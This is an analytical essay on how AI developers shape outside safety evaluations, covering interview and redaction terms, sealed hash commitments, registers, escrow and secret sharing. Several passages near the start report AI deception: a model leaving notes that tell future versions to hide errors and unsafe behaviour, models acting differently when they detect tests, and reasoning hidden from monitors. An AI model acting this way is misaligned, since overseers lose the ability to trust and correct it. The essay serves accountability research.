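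1. OpenAI's training gave its models no reason to engage in subversion.
2. The models do not turn to it even under demanding tests and red teaming.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason its way towards it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Subversion here means working covertly against the developer's intentions, and red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. These claims are worth testing because each is specific enough to be wrong. They also depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth claim fails, and finding no problems in internal use is then weak evidence for the third. Support for the second depends on the quality of the tests, and earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

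The four claims leave out some dangers. An agent that breaks into an outside company's computers to finish its task may be dangerous without subverting anything its developer intended. METR has more freedom to look for such dangers, because it would set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected and keep revising its searches and experiments as it learned more. A contract can protect against a biased question by giving the evaluator this freedom, or at least by letting it list the questions it wanted to ask and could not. Apollo has secured the second protection, since its reports will name questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI recommends in its guidance on third-party evaluations that reports specify which claim the set-up was meant to test.

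Goodfire's work looks the least like a check on behalf of outsiders. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. The work may be valuable for safety, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent assessment.

A developer can also accept a hard question but choose which models the evaluator tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Whether or not Apollo would count this as subversion, an assessment that covered GPT-5.6 Sol could reach a very different result from one that left it out.

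Suppose a developer has completed ten training runs, two of which contain serious misbehaviour, and an evaluator may examine three. If the three are chosen at random, the evaluator has a 53% probability of getting at least one of the bad runs. If the developer chooses them after seeing its own monitoring records, the probability can be zero. The best wording selects runs by a rule the developer cannot manipulate afterwards, such as every run above a certain size. OpenAI's agreement with METR does reasonably well by this standard because it specifies "our largest run", although this leaves the smaller runs unexamined.

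The version of the model matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly test whether the safeguards worked in the final configuration. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. A contract should therefore either guarantee a test of the version that the developer will release or require the report to name the version tested. (Hardware attestation, a processor's signed statement of what it ran, could in principle show that the two are the same.)

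### Employees, internal messages and time

Employees can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out. They may know that a colleague ran a different test first, or that a team argued over a threshold after seeing the scores. A developer can withhold such evidence by choosing which employees the evaluator interviews.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably put off an employee with bad news, because the company would learn who had come forward. Under Anthropic's agreement, by contrast, the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on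 alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It would be better still to give evaluators an explicit right to speak privately with anyone whose work is relevant, and to ban companies from asking evaluators who said what.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

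OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. These points soften the restrictions, but they do not show that assessors have access like an employee's. The appeal to missing standards is also rather weak, because Anthropic and METR had announced a working example a month earlier, and over a hundred researchers and organisation leaders had published minimum conditions two months earlier.

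Some of the dispute comes from the phrase "employee-like", which could describe the access of anyone from a receptionist to the head of research. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is more useful because it specifies a job. An evaluator with less access than those teams can then point to the difference.

The contract should cover access to internal messages separately. Formal documents tend to record a decision and the final reasons for it, while messages are more likely to include the alternatives, early results and doubts, with dates. If a developer tried four versions of a test and kept the easiest, a message thread may be the only remaining record of the other three. Full access would expose private and legally protected conversations, so a developer has a fair reason to resist it. Instead, the developer could let the evaluator search the channels of the teams that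 built and tested the model, and could keep a record of every thread it withholds.

Short visits can leave problems undiscovered even when the developer grants every request. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave three outside researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

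Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains the behaviour in question and an evaluator can read 200 carefully in a day. The chance of seeing at least one example is 33% after two days, 70% after six and 98% after twenty. A reader learns little if an evaluator finds nothing in two days, so the report should state the time spent and the share of the material that people read themselves.

Apollo's agreement is a large improvement by this measure. Six people working full-time for four months would put in roughly 500 working days, compared with about 30 in the pilot with METR and Redwood and at most 18 for the three researchers after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's narrower access to people may matter less when it has so much time to examine records, provided it gets the right ones. A contract should still let the evaluator extend its stay when it finds something, since a fixed end date gives the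 developer a reason to answer slowly.

### What the evaluator may publish

Redaction can remove a finding or, less obviously, keep the conclusion and remove the evidence supporting it. The simplest way for a developer to tilt a report in its favour is to define "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If almost everything an embedded evaluator learns counts as confidential, the company can in effect veto the report.

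Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow areas. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. Under its agreement with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

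Anthropic's approach is easier to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a passage concerns customer data but not why a company wanted it removed. If a passage is both confidential and embarrassing, OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality. But even with a narrow list, a trade secret can also be a safety finding. For example, if a developer adopted an architecture that let a model reason without writing its reasoning out as text, monitors would find it much harder to catch misbehaviour. The developer's use of that architecture would be both a trade secret and a major safety finding. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

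The contract therefore needs a way to handle disputes over redactions. METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they conceal. This puts some pressure on Anthropic, but readers still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted passage. It would help more to have a neutral person read both versions and publish a ruling. The process also needs a deadline, since a redaction that takes three months can delay a warning until after the model's release.

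Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in writing, which Apollo calls a formal attestation. This rule is reasonable in itself, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumour as fact, but it causes problems when combined with the other restrictions. Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a team discarded an unfavourable test. To publish this, Apollo needs either OpenAI's written confirmation or records of the test, and OpenAI also controls access to the records.

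Apollo's main protection is that if OpenAI declines to make a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. How much readers learn from this depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose Apollo asks for 50 statements, ten of them about damaging facts. If OpenAI refuses eight of the damaging ones and four of the 40 harmless ones, two thirds of its refusals conceal something damaging, and readers should be suspicious of each. If it refuses 80% of both kinds, only a fifth of its 40 refusals conceal something damaging, the same proportion as among all the requests. A developer could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing often. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many statements it requested and received, because 40 refusals out of 50 would look bad in itself.

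The right to mention what is missing is probably the most valuable publication term for an outsider, and it doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets. METR and Redwood lacked this right in the summer pilot. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own, so readers of their summary can't tell whether it is complete. They disclosed that restriction and said they expected more transparency in future. The pilot's terms were stricter than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, which lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

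### Comparing the terms proposed with the terms granted

In 2026, METR published the terms it wanted before it announced the terms it had got, which gave outsiders a partial view of what developers had turned down. METR's list of publications shows that in July it outlined the access outsiders might need to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. In October, it proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also proposed a way to assess alignment in which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

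OpenAI's November agreement gives METR saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, treats this as a sign that the assessment is not independent. Whether or not Mother Jones is right, the footnote is good evidence that OpenAI granted less than METR had proposed, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to describe its own agreement as narrower than it was.

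Comparing METR's proposal with the terms OpenAI agreed to shows what was reduced much more clearly than why. OpenAI may have wanted to protect secrets, limit the cost of a first attempt or keep METR away from something. METR's proposal also described an ideal, and an evaluator about to negotiate may ask for more than it needs. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need OpenAI's reason for each reduction. Leaving out a tool that would take months to secure is easy to excuse. It would be more worrying if OpenAI had excluded a training run after seeing its monitoring records.

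The comparison is less informative for Anthropic. METR published its proposed interview and publication terms only a day before Anthropic announced their agreement, and the two had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the proposal may reflect what METR already knew it would get. An evaluator that wants its proposal to serve as a benchmark should publish it before talks begin and state which terms it would refuse to work without.

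TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports Apollo's argument that a truly independent evaluation needs an employee's level of access, including all useful data, logs and documents, even when the developer would like to hide them. Apollo accepted less access for the pilot, but got OpenAI's permission to explain the terms and limits of its work publicly. This lets outsiders compare the access Apollo had with the access it says is needed.

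A developer's agreements with different evaluators also show some of the terms it could have offered. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for dictating different terms to each assessor, and those differences are useful evidence of what OpenAI was able to offer. OpenAI let METR set its own priorities within a training run, so it would have to explain why Apollo could not do the same within the models Apollo examines. Similarly, Anthropic's third tier shows that publication without approval is possible, which makes its reasons for not allowing this in the first tier harder to defend.

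### Standard terms and tailored ones

Most evaluators don't publish proposals, and a shared standard can then serve as the benchmark. On 18 September 2026, a group of more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They should have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings.
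- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and any redaction process should have a time limit.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through funding.
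- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting the conditions on access and publication. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo clearly falls short on access and on conversations with staff. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. This suggests that an unenforced standard does little to improve a single evaluator's bargaining position. It doesn't mean that Steinhardt changed his mind.

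The conditions also leave developers room to tilt an evaluation, because they allow redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property" and a developer will have its own view of what is critical. The signatories say that their list is not comprehensive and point to AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, as an example of terms that companies could adopt. They cite METR's Frontier Risk Report, a Transluce evaluation concerning mental health and the principles of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as early uses of the standard. With a standard of this kind, an evaluator can make a specific complaint about access by naming the clause that the developer would not sign.

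*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by how much confidence they justify instead of setting one minimum. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. Two evaluators might both report that they found no subversion, one after two days with selected documents and the other after a year with full access. A published level would stop readers from giving the two reports equal weight. Apollo's four months with selected records would presumably belong towards the lower end. The weakness of any such scale is that one label summarises many terms, so a developer can meet the requirements that count towards the level and set the other terms in its own favour.

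Developers tend to prefer flexible terms. The Frontier Model Forum, their association, favours fitting the terms to each assessment, and OpenAI says that its assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". This is reasonable because a biologist who reviews a chapter on biological weapons doesn't need the training code, and each extra person with access to secrets increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) restricts which transcripts its own researchers can see and which programs their computers can run. Even so, in August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

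Other proposed security measures would hamper evaluators more. According to Reuters, developers and evaluators have talked about having company staff observe embedded teams, and about barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would make candid interviews difficult. A ban on working elsewhere would tie evaluators more closely to a single client and make it harder for them to notice when one company's practice is unusually poor. If the concern is leaks, a waiting period for the individuals who saw the secrets would do less damage than a ban on the whole organisation.

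Setting terms separately for each assessment also gives a developer many chances to choose terms that favour it. A fixed set of minimum terms would still allow legitimate differences if the developer had to publish each exception and the reason for it. But the reasons for tailoring terms apply mainly to access, and much less to publication. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Such a narrow task can justify limited access, but it does not explain why SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

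Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes, but a right of approval would let Anthropic publish the favourable reviews and hold back the others without readers being able to tell. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this one. In the meantime, Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by announcing every first-tier review when it begins, so that readers could notice if a report were missing.

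## Sealing plans and tests before results are known

A developer that announces every outside review when it begins cannot quietly drop an unfavourable one. Similarly, a developer has much less room to select training schedules, thresholds and test questions in its own favour if it commits to them before it knows which versions will suit it. It could commit by publishing them, but it has good reason to keep a schedule from its rivals, and a test loses its value once models have trained on the answers. It therefore needs a way to commit to a document while keeping it secret.

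### How a hash commitment works

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. A *hash commitment* uses the hash to fix a secret document, so its owner can reveal it later but not change it.

Suppose a developer wants to fix the start date of its next *pretraining* run, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It would take these steps:

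1. It writes the plan in a file, for example "Pretraining of model M starts on 16 November 2026".
2. It adds a *salt*, which is a long random number that it keeps secret.
3. It computes the hash of the plan and the salt together, and publishes the hash with a trusted timestamp. This is a signed statement from an outside party of when it received the hash.
4. After the agreed date, it publishes the plan and the salt.
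5. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

A commitment is *hiding* if nobody can work out the plan from the hash, and *binding* if the developer cannot find a different plan that gives the same hash.

Hiding the plan depends on the salt. Without one, a rival that guesses the plan's wording can hash it with each of the 365 possible dates in a year and see which result matches, which takes a laptop about a millisecond. The same problem affects any secret with few possible values, such as a threshold between 0 and 100 or the name of one of five evaluators. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

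Binding depends on the hash function. In 2007, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published an MD5 hash of what they said was their prediction of the next US presidential election winner. They had prepared twelve files, each naming a different winner and all with the same hash, to show that MD5 was no longer safe. Nobody has found a comparable weakness in SHA-256, for which the best general method of finding two files with the same hash takes about 10³⁸ attempts.

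Someone other than the developer has to issue the timestamp, because the developer could alter a date on its own website. The timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the developer believed in it or that it was the only plan.

### Sealing twelve plans and opening one

A developer can repeat the trick with the twelve predictions without breaking SHA-256. It writes twelve plans, each with a different starting month, and seals them separately. If training starts in January, it can open the January plan to show that it kept to its schedule, the November plan to show that it held back for two months, or the October plan to show that it held back for three. Whichever plan it opens will pass the check, and outsiders who don't know about the other eleven will have no reason to doubt it.

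The remedy is a public register whose operator numbers every entry in order, accepts only one entry per subject, and publishes a list of entries that their owners did not open by the due date. A developer could still seal extra plans elsewhere, so counterparties would have to ignore any commitment not in the register.

The rule of one entry per subject is the hardest to apply, because the developer usually describes the subject. A developer could register "our next large model" and "our next general-purpose model" as two subjects, then decide later which one a training run belonged to. The register would need a definition that leaves less room for choice, such as the next run above a stated amount of computation. It should also let developers change their plans, since some changes are sensible, but record each change as a dated amendment and keep the old version.

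The register's operator needs checking too, because it could delete an embarrassing entry as a favour. A common safeguard is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Removing or editing an old entry then changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the register can detect the change.

### What registers did for medical trials

AI developers have no register of this kind, but medicine has used public registers for more than twenty years. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. Researchers must name their *primary outcome*, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. This matters because a trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level.

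Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%).

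A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, but registration may not be the whole cause. Registration began at about the same time for all the trials, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Some of the early successes, such as treating high blood pressure in older people, have held up well, so selection can't explain all of them.

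Kaplan and Irvin could test some rival explanations for the fall. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo rather than another active treatment had not changed. Industry sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Several of the later trials also found benefits on measures other than the primary outcome, and without a registered outcome, researchers could have presented one of these as the main result. Registration therefore probably accounts for part of the fall, but the study does not show how much.

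Registration also fails if nobody compares the finished work with the original entry. The COMPare project, led by the Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) found that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without labelling them as new.

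The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Some editors objected that register entries can be incomplete or out of date, and that researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. Both points are true, but COMPare accepted any change that the researchers had declared. The journals responded this way even though they had publicly endorsed guidelines against undeclared changes, so an AI register that relied on goodwill would probably do no better. Its operator should compare registered plans with reported results itself and publish mismatches by a deadline.

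Anthropic's safety policy is a milder example among developers. In 2023, the company promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which set safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped the promise without noting this in its main version history, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed the change. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. If the 2023 policy had been internal, outsiders would have had no earlier version to compare with the current one.

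### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that depends on such a plan. It proposes laws to slow AI development and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including a delay in pretraining its next model. The delay was to last "at least six weeks, from November to January", according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

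Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in a document with more legal force, the S-1 it filed on 26 October. A company must file this registration document before selling shares to the US public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to protect against theft of its weights and intellectual property.

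| | Share filing, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "More than a month" | "At least six weeks" |
| Dates | None reported | "From November to January" |
| Stated purpose | Security against theft | Security against theft, and alignment |
| How Anthropic presented it | As a risk to revenue and its competitive position | As a voluntary safety measure |

The critical blog Tech Trenches treats the two statements as describing the same delay to two audiences. This is the simplest reading, since six weeks is more than a month and both statements concern the next frontier model. But Anthropic may instead have lengthened the delay between the two dates, or delayed two different runs. NDTV described training as paused for over a month, which could suggest that the delay had ended by late October. A register entry identifying the run would settle the question.

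If it was the same delay, the filing proves that Anthropic had announced it five weeks before the essay and did not invent it for the occasion. The filing is weaker evidence of the original start date. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date and that only Anthropic's own documents support either the plan or the delay. The dates are also vague, since a delay of at least six weeks from some day in November to some day in January could last anywhere from 42 to 91 days.

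Legal liability makes the filing more credible than the essay. In the United States, buyers of the shares can sue over an important false statement in a registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. But liability deters a company from hiding bad news more than it deters it from exaggerating a risk. Investors would struggle to show that they lost money because a training run had started on time after all. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic delayed a run, but weak evidence that the delay was as long as Amodei later wrote.

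One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway, which would make the delay part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. That seems likely if Anthropic had told a plain lie that hundreds of employees could recognise. It is much less likely if the November date was merely optimistic, because few employees would know which date the managers expected.

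A third commenter pointed to Anthropic's other costly steps. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues it had found. These figures also come from Anthropic, but staff moves on that scale would be hard to fake. The steps make it more believable that security was the reason for the delay. They do not show when training would otherwise have begun, since a company could do all this and still train on schedule.

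Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. A delay that no rival had to match would be evidence against that conclusion, if outsiders could confirm its length.

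### What a sealed schedule would have proved

Anthropic could have registered a hash of its training schedule in August 2026, with an entry giving 16 November as the start date of its next large run. If it had revealed that entry on 30 November, anyone could have confirmed that the date was recorded before the essay, the share filing and presumably the decision to delay. That would have answered the complaint that nobody saw the original date. This would have placed little burden on Anthropic, because the schedule would have stayed secret until the company chose to discuss it.

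The sealed schedule would not have shown that Anthropic expected to start on 16 November. A developer can seal a date earlier than it can realistically meet, so that an ordinary delay looks like restraint. Inflated plans are an even bigger problem when rivals agree to cut back from their stated plans. Once a developer routinely seals its schedules, its record gives some protection. If its last ten runs started five weeks late on average, probably only about one week of a six-week delay is restraint.

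Other documents can also expose a padded plan. A company that really intends to start a large run in mid-November will have reserved processors, assigned engineers and prepared data for that date. An evaluator with inside access could compare these records with the sealed schedule. Even without a sealed schedule, it could check the company's plan against the records, but it would have to trust that nobody had edited them. METR would have been well placed to do this. Tech Trenches reports that METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which includes the date of the share filing. Anthropic could still ask METR to look up the original date and publish what it finds.

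A developer that can choose when to seal its plan can seal a November date after privately deciding on January. A fixed rule, such as sealing a schedule on the first day of every quarter, removes that choice. It also means that rivals learn nothing from the fact that a developer has sealed something.

A sealed schedule also would not have shown that Anthropic's processors did no pretraining in the meantime, since proving that requires evidence of what the machines ran. Nothing in the schedule would have shown the reason for the delay. Anthropic could have documented the reason by sealing its decision memo, which would show whether alignment was already among the reasons in October, when the reported passage of the filing mentioned only theft.

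The end of the delay is easier to make verifiable than its start, because it was still to come when Amodei wrote. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. Anthropic could answer most of this objection by registering its conditions before January, such as the security tests the new clusters must pass. If it then started training without meeting them, it would have to explain why. It could withhold details that would help a thief until it has fixed the weaknesses.

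Sealing would help less with another of Anthropic's voluntary measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. It could register a list of exempt projects in advance. It could also publish a hash of its usage log each day, so that nobody could later change the log undetected. But a hash cannot prove that the log is complete, so someone would still have to inspect the system that produces it.

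### Leaving documents and keys with an escrow agent

A hash commitment leaves the developer in control of the document. If the plan turns out to be embarrassing, the developer can refuse to reveal it or claim to have lost the salt. A register makes the refusal public, but readers still don't learn what the document contains. An *escrow agent* solves this by holding the document and releasing it on conditions that both sides agreed beforehand, such as a date, the release of a model or a ruling in a dispute. The agent should check what it receives, since a developer could otherwise deposit a meaningless file. Publishing a hash as well lets readers check that the agent has not altered the document.

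An escrow agent can also hold a test's questions, answers and grading program, and run the test without giving the developer any of them. For example, if an agent had held the original grading program for MASK, it could have scored each new Grok model the same way, whatever changes xAI made to its own version.

A single agent can leak the document, lose it or give in to pressure. The usual remedy is to encrypt the document and split the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that works for any number of holders. To let any three of five holders open a document, the method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not.

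Suppose the key is 42. The developer picks two random numbers, 17 and 5, and forms the function *f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*². It does all the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The five holders receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 64, 96, 37, 89 and 50. The key is *f*(0), and the first three holders can recover it as 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one curve of this form through their two points, so all 101 keys remain equally likely. Real keys are much larger, but the method is the same.

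Splitting the key protects against both lost shares and early opening. If each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, the chance that three or more lose theirs, leaving the document locked, is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single agent holding the whole key. Likewise, if each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to open the document early, the chance that three or more are willing is 0.9%. But this protection depends on the holders being independent. Three evaluators that all rely on one developer for business may give in to the same pressure. A sensible group of five might include the developer, a rival, a government office, an evaluator and a university. The developer could then neither open the document alone nor stop the other four from opening it.

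### Who held the answers to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is an example of a test whose holder depended on one of the companies taking it. The research institute Epoch AI released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

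In January 2025, after criticism on LessWrong, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the institute should have been more open and said its contract had kept it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was also preparing a *held-out set*, a group of problems it would keep back to check OpenAI's results. It later specified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them.

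Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was legitimate, but Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. That was the right position. The arrangement could prove little when OpenAI announced the score, because the held-out set was not ready and outsiders could not inspect a verbal agreement. Even a developer that never trains on a test can benefit from having the answers, because it can try many set-ups in private and announce the best result.

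When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's December test. The gap may reflect differences between the tests. Epoch used a newer version of the problem set, OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested. If an escrow agent had fixed the questions, the model version and the computing limit before the first test, the two scores would have been comparable.

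Held-out problems can be a more direct check, because a model that has benefited from leaked answers should do worse on problems whose answers did not leak. For Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, OpenAI had access to 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back another 20. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. The model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, so the results showed no sign of cheating. With so few problems, this is only moderately reassuring, since the held-out ones may have been easier. Choosing them at random would have made a difference in difficulty less likely.

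A held-out set also becomes less secure each time it is used. An evaluator testing a model on the developer's computers has to send it the questions, which the developer could in principle save and have mathematicians solve. An escrow agreement can require the agent to run the model on machines the developer does not control, or to retire each question after one use, but both are expensive. Cheaper protections are to put the ban on training in writing, name the funder from the start and let the evaluator keep ownership of the held-out questions. Epoch could have asked for all three before it accepted OpenAI's money.

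## Drawing terms and samples by lot

Two sides could draw lots for other things besides held-out test problems. Drawing lots is the best answer to suspicion when several options are acceptable and the sides disagree only about who picks. For example, five evaluators may all be qualified, or any of 40 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) may be suitable for a test. One side's reasons for preferring an option would add little, and the other side would wonder whether they were the real ones. If one option is clearly better, drawing lots wastes that knowledge. Drawing lots also shifts suspicion to the draw itself, so neither side should be able to steer it.

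### Flipping a coin with someone you distrust

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide by phone who gets the car. If Alice flips a coin and tells Bob that he lost, he has no reason to believe her. Blum's solution, slightly simplified, has four steps:

1. Bob multiplies two secret prime numbers and gives Alice the product, *n*.
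2. Alice picks a random number, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by *n*.
3. Bob guesses which of two types Alice's number belongs to.
4. Alice reveals her number. Bob wins if he guessed right.

Suppose Bob's primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and Alice picks 9. Its square is 81, so she sends Bob the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 77 give that remainder: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to calculate, is +1 for 9 and 68, and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob can work out all four numbers because he knows the primes, but he can't tell which one Alice picked, so he has an even chance of guessing whether its symbol is +1 or −1. If he guesses right, Alice could cheat by claiming she had picked 2. But she doesn't know that 2 would work, and finding it would be as hard as finding Bob's primes (9 − 2 is 7, which is one of them). This is easy with small primes, so Blum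 proposed primes of 80 digits. Today they would have to be longer.

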